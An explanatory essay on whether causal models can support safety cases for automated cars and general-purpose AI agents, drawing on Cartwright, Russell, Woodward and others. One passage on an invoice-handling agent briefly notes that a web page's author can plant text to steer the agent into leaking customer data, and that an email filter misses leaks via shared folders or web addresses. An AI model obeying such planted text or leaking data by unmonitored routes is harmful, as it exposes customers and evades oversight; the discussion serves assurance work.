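# Limits of causal models as a basis for assuring the safety of AI in open environments

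## What are causal models and safety cases, and how does one come to rest on the other?

A causal model describes how some quantities depend on others, in a form that lets one work out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed one of them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, and regulators and AI developers now use them for AI systems too. Nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet, so a safety case needs a way to infer from test results how the system will behave in untested situations, and very often it relies on a causal model to do this.

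Some philosophers of science hold that a causal model is true only in a setting shielded from outside interference. Automated cars work on public roads and AI agents work on the internet, where there is little shielding. If those philosophers are right, some arguments for the safety of AI that rely on causal models are weaker than they seem.

### Causal models

The standard kind of causal model is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) describes its four parts: the variables the model explains, the outside variables it takes as given, one equation for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. Each equation contains only the direct causes of its variable, so one can also draw the model as a diagram with an arrow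 from each direct cause to its effect.

Take an automated car that must stop before it hits something. Rain lowers the friction between tyre and road, and friction and speed together set the braking distance. Rain and speed (v) are the outside variables here. Friction (μ) and braking distance (d) are the explained ones, with these equations:

- μ = 0.7 on a dry road, 0.4 in rain
- d = v² / (2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s²

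The formula for d comes from the kinetic energy that braking has to remove, ½mv². Friction removes μmg of it per metre, so d is ½mv² divided by μmg, and the mass m cancels out. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car needs about 16 m to stop on a dry road and about 29 m on a wet one.

A causal model adds to this ordinary physics a distinction between observing a value and setting it. Suppose the car's software slows to 12 m/s whenever it rains, which adds an arrow from rain to speed, and suppose one stop in five happens in rain. The car's log will show longer stops from 12 m/s than from 15 m/s, because all the slow stops happened on wet roads. An analyst would be wrong to conclude that driving faster shortens the stop. The analyst needs to know how far the car would travel before stopping if somebody fixed its speed at 12 m/s in all weather.

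| Speed | Average braking distance in the log | Average if somebody fixes that speed in all weathers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 18.3 m | 12.1 m |
| 15 m/s | 16.4 m | 18.8 m |

The two speeds rank in opposite orders in the log and under the intervention. Pearl's notation for fixing the speed is do(v = 12), which replaces the equation for speed with v = 12 and leaves every other equation unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as surgery on the model and warns that acting on a variable is fundamentally different from conditioning on an observation of it.

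In terms of probabilities, the model with the slowing software factors into one term per variable:

P(rain) × P(v | rain) × P(μ | rain) × P(d | v, μ)

The intervention removes the term P(v | rain), since rain no longer affects the speed, and sets v = 12 in the last term. Richens and Everitt (2024) give the general rule in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* and use it to define a causal model as a probabilistic model whose graph gives the right answer for every such intervention.

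Leaving the other equations alone, as that definition requires, is easy on paper, but a real intervention has to leave the mechanisms they describe unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the randomised drug trial as an attempt to do this. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance, which normally influence who takes it, no longer do. With the car, a cap on speed must change the speed and nothing else that affects the stop. It probably doesn't change the friction of the road, but it may well change how other drivers, who aren't in the model, behave around a car that drives slowly in sunshine.

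The braking equations also leave out slope, worn tyres, spilled diesel, brake failure and the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect. Every causal model has omissions like these, and by convention its users assume that every unlisted factor stays at a value for which the equations hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a model of a gas grill, in which the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. The flame also depends on oxygen, but the model has no variable for it, so whoever uses the model assumes that the air contains enough.

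Air temperature is such a factor for the car. On ice, friction falls to about 0.1 and the braking distance at 15 m/s rises to about 115 m, four times the distance in rain. No setting of the rain variable gives that result, because the model allows only friction values of 0.7 and 0.4. The formula for d still gives the right distance on ice when given the right friction value. The equation linking friction to rain fails, because it holds only for roads above freezing.

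One could fix this by adding temperature to the list. Other omissions are harder to fix because the list itself changes from moment to moment. Howard and Kunze point out that the number and kind of road users around a car keep changing, whereas an ordinary structural model has a fixed set of variables, so they had to extend the formalism to let vehicles come and go. Richens and Everitt likewise note that an intervention doesn't naturally represent a change in the set of environment variables. A model can handle an unusual value of a variable it already has, but there is nothing to set when something arrives that has no variable.

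### Safety cases

Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper quotes a standard definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, which says a safety case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The claim of safety therefore applies to the system only in that environment.

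The usual structure has three elements, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define as follows. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that gets one from the evidence to the claim. A very small safety case for the car might run:

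- Claim: on level asphalt, wet or dry, with the air temperature above freezing and at speeds up to 15 m/s, the car stops short of any stationary obstacle in its lane.
- Argument: the sensors detect such obstacles at 40 m or more. The car covers 7.5 m in the half second before the brakes bite, and then needs at most 29 m to stop. That makes about 36 m, which is less than 40.
- Evidence: friction measurements on wet and dry asphalt, brake tests on a track, and records of the distance at which the sensors picked up test obstacles.

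The context is the first half of the claim, up to the speed limit. The causal model, here the braking equations, is part of the argument. It links evidence from perhaps a few hundred stops on one track to a claim about every stop on every road that fits the description. Without the equations, the evidence would apply only to that track.

Cases of this kind now matter in law. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In March, the law firm Sidley's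 *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the draft rules set no quantitative performance requirements and called the safety case their "center of gravity". When a regulation has no numerical pass mark, approval has to depend on the quality of the argument.

A manufacturer can avoid the model only up to a point by driving many miles and counting the failures, because the result depends on which situations the test includes. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% when cats and dogs appear in the proportions in which they live in Germany. The results differ because each test set amounts to a different assumption about what the system will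 meet, and Wiesbrock proposes writing that assumption down as a probabilistic model of the environment. This model describes how often situations occur and need not describe what causes what, but somebody still has to show that it fits the place where the system will work.

### Operational design domains and open environments

Engineers state the context of an automated vehicle's safety case as an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend the vehicle to work. According to Sidley, the UN draft requires a manufacturer to describe the geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, the speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users. This approach is attractive because, as *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) explains, developers and assessors can work through a defined set of parameters instead of having to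 account for an infinite range of real conditions.

For the small safety case above, the domain is level asphalt, wet or dry, above freezing, at up to 15 m/s. The temperature limit excludes most icy roads from the case but doesn't make the car any safer on ice. Whoever operates the car therefore has to commit to keeping it off the road in a frost, and the case depends on their doing so.

A domain description can also be correct but leave out something that matters. For example, two cities can have the same road types, weather and speed limits but differ in whether pedestrians wait for the light. A drafting proposal for the guidance on the UN rules, listed on the vehicle regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, covers manufacturers that want to operate in a new area. If the area fits the existing domain, the description may not need to change. But the safety case needs an amendment if people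 there drive differently, or if the manufacturer hasn't shown that the car can obey the local traffic laws.

An environment is open when nobody can list all its relevant objects, influences and actors in advance. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), engineers at Bosch, count public roads among such environments. Their first reason is that a real road has endlessly many characteristics and possible interactions, so no formal description of it is complete. Their second is that it keeps changing, so things nobody has seen before can turn up after the product is on sale. They add that nobody can say what is relevant without knowing the system. For example, metal structures beside the road matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation probably matters only if the car has a heat sensor or the heat disturbs some other component.

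The car already works in an open environment, but much of that environment is familiar. Roads have a standard form, most drivers obey the law most of the time, and the physics of braking doesn't change from one town to the next. A general-purpose AI agent has far fewer such regularities to rely on. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents, distinguishes agents that serve a single domain from general-purpose agents, which take on an open-ended range of tasks with broad tools such as file editing, a command line and internet access. Suppose a company asks a general-purpose agent to settle a dispute over an invoice. The agent may read some emails, log in to a supplier's website, find that the two firms' records disagree, and write a short program to compare them. Nobody could have listed beforehand which files, sites and people would matter.

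*Work Agents* (2026) calls this dimension "work openness". At one end, the request specifies the task's objects, rules and actors. At the other, the agent has to discover them while it acts, including what other people have changed in the meantime and what it has permission to do.

A safety case for the invoice agent can easily take the same form as the one for the car. The claim could be that the agent never sends customer data outside the company. The argument could be that data leaves only by email and that a filter checks every outgoing email. The evidence could be ten thousand test runs without a leak. This argument also contains a causal model, in which email is the only route from the agent to a leak. But the agent could also leak data by saving its comparison in a folder that somebody has shared with a contractor, or by putting a customer's name into a web address while looking something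 up. The model includes neither route. The agent also faces a different kind of hazard from the ice that makes a car skid, because the author of a web page can deliberately write text to steer the agent into a leak.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes giving such an agent an operational design domain. It also notes that the existing vocabulary for describing these domains consists of attributes specific to vehicles, such as road infrastructure and weather, and that most assessments of algorithms audit a system's general properties without regard to where it operates. Lee and colleagues see a further obstacle. Classical safety cases assume well-specified boundaries and a configuration that stays fixed after certification, but a company that builds on another firm's language model may find that the model has changed without notice, which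 leaves the system partly unknown as well as its environment.

### From the model to the world

The car's safety case and the agent's both rely on the same inference:

1. According to the model, the system is safe.
2. The model is adequate to the environment.
3. Therefore, the system is safe in that environment.

For the car, checking the claim about the model takes only simple arithmetic, since 7.5 m plus 29 m is less than 40 m. For more complicated systems, the check may require simulation or a formal proof. Several proposals for AI safety call for such a proof, relative to a description of the environment that they call a world model. The check can be difficult, but people mostly agree on what would count as success.

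The disputed premise concerns adequacy. On a clear night, a road surface can freeze while the air above it stays a degree or two warmer. A car driving in these conditions is within its stated domain because the safety case specifies only the air temperature. The argument's arithmetic is still correct, but the car needs more than 120 m to stop and hits the obstacle.

Poddey and colleagues describe how engineers generally get from the real environment to a written specification through a series of simplifications. Each simplification rests on assumptions, which are often unspoken. If one of those assumptions is false, the system can meet the specification, pass every check against it, and still malfunction.

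How much the inference proves depends on what "adequate" means. On a strict reading, a model is adequate if whatever is safe according to the model is also safe in the environment. The conclusion then follows with certainty, but the premise that the model is adequate already assumes most of what one wanted to find out, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish it for an environment whose contents nobody can list. On a looser reading, a model is adequate if its predictions have matched observation so far. Engineers can establish that by testing, but both premises can then be true and the conclusion false. For example, a car tested only in summer may be unsafe in winter even if the model predicted every test result correctly.

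The strict reading asks for less than it may seem to. Poddey and colleagues stress that no model is complete and correct in every respect, only sufficiently so for some purpose in some context. The braking model can be wrong about nearly everything that happens on a road, provided that it never gives too short a distance in the stated conditions. But that requirement covers every influence on braking that could arise in those conditions, including those nobody thought to list.

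## Why might a causal model be true only in a shielded setting?

The braking model in the car's safety case fails on ice because it leaves out the temperature of the road surface. In *How To Do Things With Causes*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (2009) gives a reason to expect such failures even when the writer of the case is careful. She argues that most causal laws, and perhaps all, hold only because a particular arrangement of parts produces them, and that they stop holding when something changes the arrangement or disturbs it from outside. If she is right, every causal model depends on such conditions, and many of them concern things for which the model has no variable.

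### Nomological machines

Cartwright's name for such an arrangement is a nomological machine, from *nomos*, the Greek for law. Her chapter *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, in *The Dappled World* (1999), gives a definition with four elements:

- The parts stay in a fixed enough arrangement.
- Each part has stable enough capacities, meaning powers to affect other things.
- The environment is stable enough, and of the right sort.
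- With repeated operation, the arrangement behaves regularly, and people write this regularity down as a law.

In a simple case, someone puts bread in a toaster and pushes the lever, and toast comes up a minute and a half later. That looks like a causal law, and it is true as long as the toaster is intact.

Cartwright's main example from physics is the solar system. Kepler found that Mars travels in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and Newton explained why. Two bodies of mass M and m at a distance r attract each other with a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant. If nothing else acts on them, a planet can trace such an ellipse around its sun. Cartwright calls this "nothing else" condition shielding. The other planets also pull on Mars, so its path departs slightly from Kepler's ellipse, but the sun's pull is so much stronger that Kepler's law is nearly true.

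That shield occurs naturally, and seeds and human bodies are natural machines too, but Cartwright thinks that predictable settings are the exception in nature and that people who want one usually have to engineer it. Engineered machines vary in how well they keep disturbances out. Her examples in the 2009 address range from toasters to the UK financial system, which had needed a state rescue only months earlier.

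Cartwright thinks that capacities carry over from one setting to another, but that a capacity alone doesn't determine what happens. Two electrons repel each other in any setting, for instance, but where they end up also depends on what surrounds them. She describes a device, designed by Towfic Shomar, in which they end up closer together. A cylinder holds one electron in place while the repulsion drives the other out through the open end, and a magnetic field then bends the second electron's path into an insulated chamber beside the first electron.

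An example from economics is closer to the models that people use for policy. A tax on a good usually raises its price. The economist Harold Hotelling built a model economy with two goods and a tax of t per unit on the first, in which the two prices change by

- dp₁ = tA/D
- dp₂ = tB/D

D is always positive. A and B depend on how the supply and demand for each good respond to the quantities of both. With only one good, the tax could only raise its price. With two goods that interact in production and consumption, A or B or both can be negative, and the tax then lowers the price of the taxed good, the other good, or both. So "taxes raise prices" is true in some economies and false in others, although the tax has the same capacity in all of them. A causal model with a positive arrow from tax to price, based on measurements in one economy, describes that economy and may not hold in others.

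### Testing a cause and using it

Someone who accepts all this might still think that causal knowledge is the right kind for deciding how to act. Cartwright herself argued for that in 1979, starting from a letter that urged her to buy life insurance from TIAA, a company that serves college teachers. The letter said that people with TIAA policies live longer on average than people with commercial ones. That was true, but only because professors tend to be healthy. She concluded that someone who wants to live longer should look for something that causes long life and ignore what is merely correlated with it.

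In the 2009 address Cartwright says that her old argument contained a mistake, and that many defenders of causal modelling still make it. The mistake is to use a formula that tests whether A causes R as if it predicted what will happen when somebody introduces A. The test formula is:

P(R | A & K) > P(R | not-A & K)

K is a situation in which all the other factors that can affect R by separate routes have fixed values. In the insurance example, K would fix lifestyle and basic health. Among people alike in these respects, those with a TIAA policy live no longer than those without, so the policy doesn't cause long life. A randomised trial applies the same test without listing the other factors, because random assignment spreads them evenly over the two groups.

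For predicting the result of introducing A, she gives a different formula:

P′(R | A & L) > P(R | not-A & K)

Here L is the situation after somebody introduces A, and P′ denotes the probabilities in that situation. The left side is the chance of R after the change, and the right side is the chance of R without A before it. The formula includes L because introducing A generally changes other things that affect R. It includes P′ because making A more common in a population changes the probability of A and may change other probabilities too.

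Cartwright illustrates the difference between K and L with California's programme to reduce class sizes. By her account, the state introduced smaller classes everywhere almost at once. With classes half as big, schools needed twice as many teachers and rooms, and there weren't enough of either. Bad teachers and rooms offset the benefit of small classes, and reading scores didn't rise as the state had hoped.

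This can happen without any error in the original research. Suppose that 60% of pupils pass a reading test in large classes with qualified teachers, and 70% pass in small classes with qualified teachers. By the test formula, small classes cause better reading. Now suppose the state halves every class, and half of the new classes get unqualified teachers, under whom only 50% of pupils pass. The state average is then (70 + 50)/2 = 60%, the same as before.

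A modeller has an easy answer to this case, which is to add the quality of teachers as a variable. Cartwright calls the problem serious but doesn't rest her argument on it. Even if every factor in K keeps its value, she says, the test licenses the prediction only if introducing A also leaves three further things as they were:

1. The other causal laws with R as their effect. The change must neither add such a law nor remove one.
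2. The law that connects A with R.
3. The two probabilities in the test formula, P(R | A & K) and P(R | not-A & K).

Pearl's do-operator meets these conditions by definition, since it replaces one equation and leaves the rest alone. Experimenters try hard to meet them too, because an experiment can't test a law that it creates or destroys. But people who want to get R introduce A in whatever way they can, which Cartwright thinks is almost never the way an experimenter would choose. A causal model can therefore give the right answer about what would happen if A changed and every other mechanism stayed the same, and still mislead somebody whose action will change those mechanisms. Cartwright and defenders of causal modelling, such as Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, disagree about whether mechanisms are separate enough for anyone to change one alone.

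### Locality and fragility

Two features of causal laws make the three conditions hard to meet. Cartwright calls one of them locality, and her example is the lever that works a car's throttle. Pushing it makes cars, trucks and tractors accelerate, and drivers trust their lives to this. But almost none of the world's levers accelerate anything. A toaster's lever may look just like the car's, so you have to know which machine a lever belongs to before you can predict what pushing it will do.

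The other feature is fragility: using a causal relation can break it. Winding up a toy soldier makes it march, unless one winds it too tightly. The more important example is Robert Lucas's criticism of economic policy models. According to Cartwright, Lucas held that economic regularities arise from many individual decisions, which depend on people's tastes and the available technology, within limits set by law, custom, institutions and psychology. When a government acts on such a regularity, it often changes those decisions and so destroys the regularity it was counting on. Economists usually illustrate this with inflation and unemployment. If unemployment has tended to fall when prices rose faster than people expected, a government may try to create jobs by letting prices rise. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they allow for it in wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

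The same thing could happen with automated cars. Suppose a trial with twenty cars in a large city shows that a new emergency brake halves the number of collisions with pedestrians. Most pedestrians in the trial don't know that the cars are automated, and they wait for a gap in the traffic as usual. If the city later has twenty thousand of these cars, people will learn that the cars always stop, and some will step out without waiting. The trial correctly measured the brake's effect for pedestrians who behaved as they did before the brake was common.

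Locality is a problem when someone uses a model in a new place, but fragility can make a model fail even in the place where it was right. Testing on site protects well against locality but poorly against fragility, unless the test is done at the same scale as the later use.

Cartwright gives no count of how often such failures occur. She says that her cases are "not untypical" and that people know this and worry about it. This is plausible for schools and economies, but less so for much of engineering. Nearly everyone who winds a toy or types on a keyboard gets the expected result, and the physics of braking applies about as well in one town as in another. Her examples show that a relation can pass every test for being causal and then fail in use, but not that most relations do.

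### Longer laws and tests of invariance

Cartwright has two objections to writing the missing conditions into a causal law, as in "pushing this lever accelerates the object, provided that the lever connects to a throttle, there is fuel in the tank, the wheels touch the ground, and so on." First, there would be an inexhaustible number of such laws, all very long and with no apparent system to them. Second, someone who had them all would still lack what matters most in practice, which is knowledge of the parts, what each can do, and what helps or endangers their working together. People need that knowledge to say when a law will break, and it also allows them to build a new machine and so make a new law.

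Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, point out that adding conditions to a law makes it apply to fewer cases. Extending the description of the planetary machine to include the other planets and even some comets makes its predictions more accurate, but more specific arrangements occur less often. They grant that adding variables to a causal diagram can often make its claims correct, but they object that a list of variables diverts attention from how the machine is put together. Knowing how it is put together, they argue, gives people a principled way to work out which disturbances to look for.

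The car's safety case would have the same problem. Its writer could restrict the claim to roads without ice, diesel, gravel, wet leaves or fresh paint, and to cars with good tyres and cool brakes. Each restriction makes the braking formula safer to use, but the claim then covers fewer roads or fewer days. The remaining claim is also hard to test. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and a few hundred stops on a test track leave most of them untried. Engineers do improve their models by adding restrictions like these. Cartwright's objections give them reason to doubt that the list will ever be complete, but not to stop adding to it.

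Defenders of causal modelling also propose relying only on invariant relations, which keep holding when circumstances change. Cartwright agrees that an invariant relation is good for predicting the results of an action, but says it needn't be causal. She returns to life insurance for an example. Her husband, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, was retiring from Oxford with a job offer from Stanford, and he assured her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. She says he was right. He could get the policy only by becoming a professor in California, away from what she calls the miasma of the Thames Valley. The correlation was a good guide because of how he would act on it, although the policy itself would do nothing for his health.

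Cartwright's main complaint about invariance is that people can't recognise it in time. Statisticians have methods for checking whether a relation is the same in several sets of data, but she finds that these methods apply to a limited range of cases and, worse, that they test after the fact, when somebody deciding whether to act needs to know beforehand. With measurements from dry and wet asphalt, an analyst can check whether the braking formula holds on both, but can't tell what happens on ice. Measurements from ice come either from cars that have already skidded or from a test that somebody ran because they already suspected ice would matter.

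The complaint is fair, but it applies to all learning from data, and a relation that has survived many different changes is surely more reliable than one that has survived few. Cartwright advises finding out what machine produces the relation. That works for a toaster, which we can take apart, but for a city's pedestrians or the websites that an AI agent visits, finding the machine may be no easier than testing for invariance.

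### Other arguments for a similar limit

Three other arguments, from philosophy and computer science, also lead to limits on causal knowledge, but they start from different premises. The oldest is Bertrand Russell's, in *On The Notion Of Cause* (1912). In his example, someone puts a penny into a ticket machine, but an earthquake upsets the machine before the ticket comes out. However short the time between a cause and its effect, something can happen in between to prevent the effect. To be sure of the ticket, one would have to include the state of the surroundings in the cause, but the more of the surroundings one includes, the less likely the same cause is to recur. If the cause includes the whole environment, the probability that it recurs is almost nil. Pemberton and Cartwright's point about longer descriptions is a modern version of this argument.

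Russell concluded that "A causes B" describes, at best, a system that happens to be isolated. He called a system "relatively isolated" for some period if it behaves the same way, within a stated margin of error, whatever the rest of the universe is like. It is "practically isolated" if some states of the rest of the universe would push it beyond that margin but there is reason to believe they don't occur. Isolation also depends on what one wants to predict, so the earth is isolated enough for predicting how stones fall but not for predicting tides, which the moon raises.

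Nearly every setting in which people use a causal model is at most practically isolated, so the model is only as good as the reason for believing that the disturbing states don't occur. Russell held that people infer isolation from the regularities they observe, and that they can't prove it in advance unless they know the complete laws. Astronomers, for example, can deduce from the law of gravitation and the small amount of matter near the solar system that the stars hardly disturb the planets.

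Russell accepted laws that apply everywhere, such as the differential equations of gravitation, but he objected to the notion of cause, which he thought advanced sciences had no use for. Cartwright accepts causes but doubts that any law applies everywhere.

John Norton's *Causation as Folk Science* (2003) develops Russell's side of this by comparing causes to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists believed heat to be. Heat is actually a form of energy, but as long as no heat turns into work and no work into heat, the amount of heat stays the same, and it spreads along a metal bar just as a fluid would. Caloric theory therefore gives the right answers for the bar, and modern physics explains why. Norton thinks that talk of causes is likewise useful in hospitable domains, where the world behaves as if causes governed it, but that causes aren't part of fundamental physics.

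His best-known argument concerns a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. If r is the distance from the top along the surface and g the acceleration due to gravity, the surface has dropped by (2/3g)r^(3/2) at that distance. For a ball of unit mass, Newton's second law then becomes

d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is r = 0 for all time, so the ball stays at the top. In another, it stays there until some moment T and then moves off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144. Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of r, so the equation holds. T can be any moment, and nothing happens at T to set the ball moving. Newton's laws don't give a probability for when it will start.

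Norton uses the example of a perfect, frictionless dome against the idea that every event has a cause, and against the suggestion that this idea could be saved by fencing off the parts of science where it fails. Even classical mechanics, where most people would expect the idea to hold, contains exceptions, and he concludes that "we do not know where to put the fence". No engineer will meet such a dome, and the example has no direct bearing on safety.

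Physicists know where the caloric model holds because they can work out from a deeper theory when heat behaves like a fluid. It is useful to ask of any causal model whether a better-established theory can be used in this way to work out where it holds. Ordinary mechanics serves this purpose for the braking formula, but nobody has such a theory for how pedestrians, competitors or fraudsters will respond to an AI system.

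In a later paper, *The Metaphysics of Causation*, Norton (2024) partly softens his view. In 2003 he had said that if calling something a cause adds no facts to a science, the word is an empty honorific. He now says this was too simple, because the label can usefully identify processes in which people can intervene. This position suits people who build causal models for practical use better, but it doesn't tell them in which settings a given model holds.

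In *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar asked why experimenters go to so much trouble. He answered that regular sequences of events hardly ever occur except in closed systems, where nothing from outside interferes and the things inside don't change their nature, and that experimenters have to create such systems. But if a law of nature were only a regular sequence of events, experimenters would be creating the laws too, and nobody could explain why their results are useful outside the laboratory. Bhaskar inferred that a law describes how some underlying mechanism tends to act. The mechanism still acts in open systems, where other mechanisms may hide or cancel its effect. Knowing the mechanism can then help to explain an event afterwards, but it isn't enough to predict one.

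Bhaskar's mechanisms are much like Cartwright's capacities, and both think the knowledge that carries over from the laboratory to the world is knowledge of what things tend to do. Bhaskar was more confident about how far this knowledge extends. He thought the laws apply in open systems just as in closed ones, since otherwise applied science would make no sense. Cartwright, in her *Introduction* to a discussion of *The Dappled World*, says that even the rules for combining capacities are supported only where scientists know how to put everything that occurs into the formula.

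John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, met a similar difficulty while trying to give computers common sense. In a 1980 paper, he considered the rule that a person can use a boat to cross a river. If it is a rowing boat, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. The boat must not leak. One can keep adding conditions indefinitely, and McCarthy called this the qualification problem. He proposed that a program should assume the only obstacles are those it can infer from what it knows, and withdraw its conclusion when it learns of another.

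This argument does not depend on any premise about laws of nature. Even if every law were universal and known to every physicist, the conditions for crossing the river would still be too many to list. McCarthy's remedy is to assume that there are no unknown obstacles. Users of causal models make a similar assumption, usually without stating it, when they treat everything they left out as having its normal value. This is sensible for planning a crossing, but a program that uses the assumption to prove the crossing will succeed has not shown that there are no unknown obstacles.

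### Three strengths of the thesis

These authors disagree about so much that it helps to separate three claims which are easy to run together:

- **No laws outside the shield:** where no nomological machine is at work, no law holds.
- **No knowledge of laws outside the shield:** laws may hold there, but nobody has good enough evidence to believe that they do.
- **No advance knowledge of a model's range:** laws may hold everywhere, and people may know it, but they can't tell beforehand how far a particular causal model reaches.

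Cartwright leans towards the strongest claim, writing in the *Introduction* that some situations may not be subject to law at all and that in these "what happens happens by hap". *The Dappled World* argues that even Newton's second law holds only in a shielded setting, since a body won't accelerate at the rate F/m if the wind is blowing too hard. A physicist will answer that F should include the force of the wind. Cartwright then asks what evidence there is that everything that can move a body is a force mechanics can represent. Physicists testing a law work hard to keep out any influence they can't model, so in her view their results support the law only for settings without such influences.

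If this argument succeeds, it establishes only the claim about knowledge. An interviewer for The Philosophers' Magazine suggested to Cartwright that a lack of models for some situations doesn't show that the laws fail there, and she agreed. For her, the question is how big an induction to make. She would extend a law to situations like those where it has worked, but she calls going further a leap of faith.

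The discovery of Neptune is a good case against Cartwright's view. Nineteenth-century astronomers saw that Uranus wasn't following the path they had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, looked for an unknown planet whose pull would explain the difference, and found one. Richard Feynman used this as an example of how trust in a law can lead to a discovery. Cartwright replies that the astronomers had described the planetary machine wrongly and that finding Neptune corrected the description. She adds in a footnote that they needed to assume only that these particular masses attract each other, which is a much weaker assumption than universal gravitation. Her view is therefore consistent with the discovery, but someone who had declined to extend Newton's law beyond the known planets would have had no reason to look for another one. The astronomers' success seems to be evidence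 for extending the law more widely. The braking example also supports this, since the formula for braking distance still holds on ice and only the crude equation for friction fails.

However, Neptune and the ice both support the weakest claim. Newton's law may well have held throughout the solar system, but a model with seven planets gave the wrong path for Uranus. Astronomers discovered the error by watching Uranus, and had no warning of it from the model itself or from its success with the other planets. Russell, Norton and McCarthy could all accept the claim about a model's range without giving up their confidence in physics.

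People can sometimes tell beforehand where a causal model will hold. Astronomers, for example, can deduce that distant stars won't disturb the planets. *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation* (Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, 2018) describes another way, which works even for people who have no idea how a system operates. They learn which visible features mark the right kind of system and what would damage it. With this knowledge, anyone can flush a toilet or grow an oak from an acorn. But people can't work out where a model holds from the model alone, or from its record in settings where it has been right. They need a deeper theory, an understanding of the parts, or experience with things of the same recognisable kind.

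In that form, the claim matters for safety cases because, before a system goes into use, its safety case has to justify the premise that its model is adequate to the environment. A proof within the model can't justify that premise. Test results help only for environments that resemble the test in the ways that matter, and the model can't be used to determine which ways those are. This problem remains even if the laws of physics are not in doubt, since a manufacturer who is certain that Newton's laws hold on every road still has to find out whether a particular road is icy.

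The manufacturer can at least draw on good outside knowledge. Mechanics and tyre research explain what friction depends on, and a century of driving has produced many warnings about bridges, shade and clear winter nights.

The company with the invoice agent has far less to rely on. Unlike an acorn, a supplier's website can change how it works without changing how it looks, and the language model inside the agent can change while its name stays the same. An attacker can also copy a marker people trust, such as the layout of a familiar login page. The ten thousand test runs in the agent's safety case are evidence that its email filter works, but they are poor evidence that customer data can leave only by email, unless someone thought of other routes, such as shared folders and web addresses, and monitored those too.

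## What do defenders of causal modelling reply?

Few defenders of causal modelling claim that a causal model holds everywhere. In James Woodward's account of causation, a causal relationship need only hold within a limited range of conditions. Judea Pearl has helped to work out the mathematical conditions under which a result from one setting can be used in another. Other critics don't address causal models but dispute Cartwright's stronger claim that parts of the world may obey no law at all.

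### Causes with a limited range

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward explains causation through interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if somebody could change Y by intervening on X. The intervention must affect Y only through X, and it mustn't be correlated with anything else that affects Y. The relation between X and Y must hold under some such interventions, but it needn't hold under all.

A spring shows why Woodward chose this standard. By Hooke's law, a spring's stretch is proportional to its load, so if it stretches 2 cm under 2 newtons, it stretches 5 cm under 5 newtons. Under 500 newtons it probably straightens for good, and the law no longer applies. Woodward's account still counts the law as causal, because within its range people can control the stretch by changing the load. On this account, Cartwright's overwound toy soldier is not an objection, because it shows where the range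 ends.

Woodward adds that invariance comes in degrees, and he compares two gas laws. The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Van der Waals's law is (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, where a allows for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre vessel, both laws give about 1 bar. In a one-litre vessel, the ideal gas law gives 24.9 bar and van der Waals's gives 22.4, which is much closer to the real pressure. Van der Waals's law is more invariant because it holds over a wider range. In the same way, the car's braking formula is more invariant than its equation for friction.

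A relation can also fail because of background conditions that it doesn't mention, and someone has to choose which of those conditions count. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Joshua Knobe discusses Samantha, whose genes lead to illiteracy only under a certain background condition. People consider what would happen without that condition and, since the connection would not hold, are inclined to deny that her genes are really the cause. Knobe thinks that which alternatives people consider depends partly on their value judgements, not only on probability. If he is right, an engineer who thinks an automated car ought to cope with frost will call the friction equation fragile, while a colleague who thinks nobody should drive in frost will call it solid.

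*Humans' Invariance Assumption*, a commentary on Woodward's later work, makes a more basic argument for looking for invariance. What somebody learns about a causal relation is useless if the relation changes before they use it, so anyone who learns from experience has to assume that some relations stay the same. That seems right, but it only justifies assuming that some relations are invariant, and a safety case needs a reason to believe that the particular relation it relies on is one of them.

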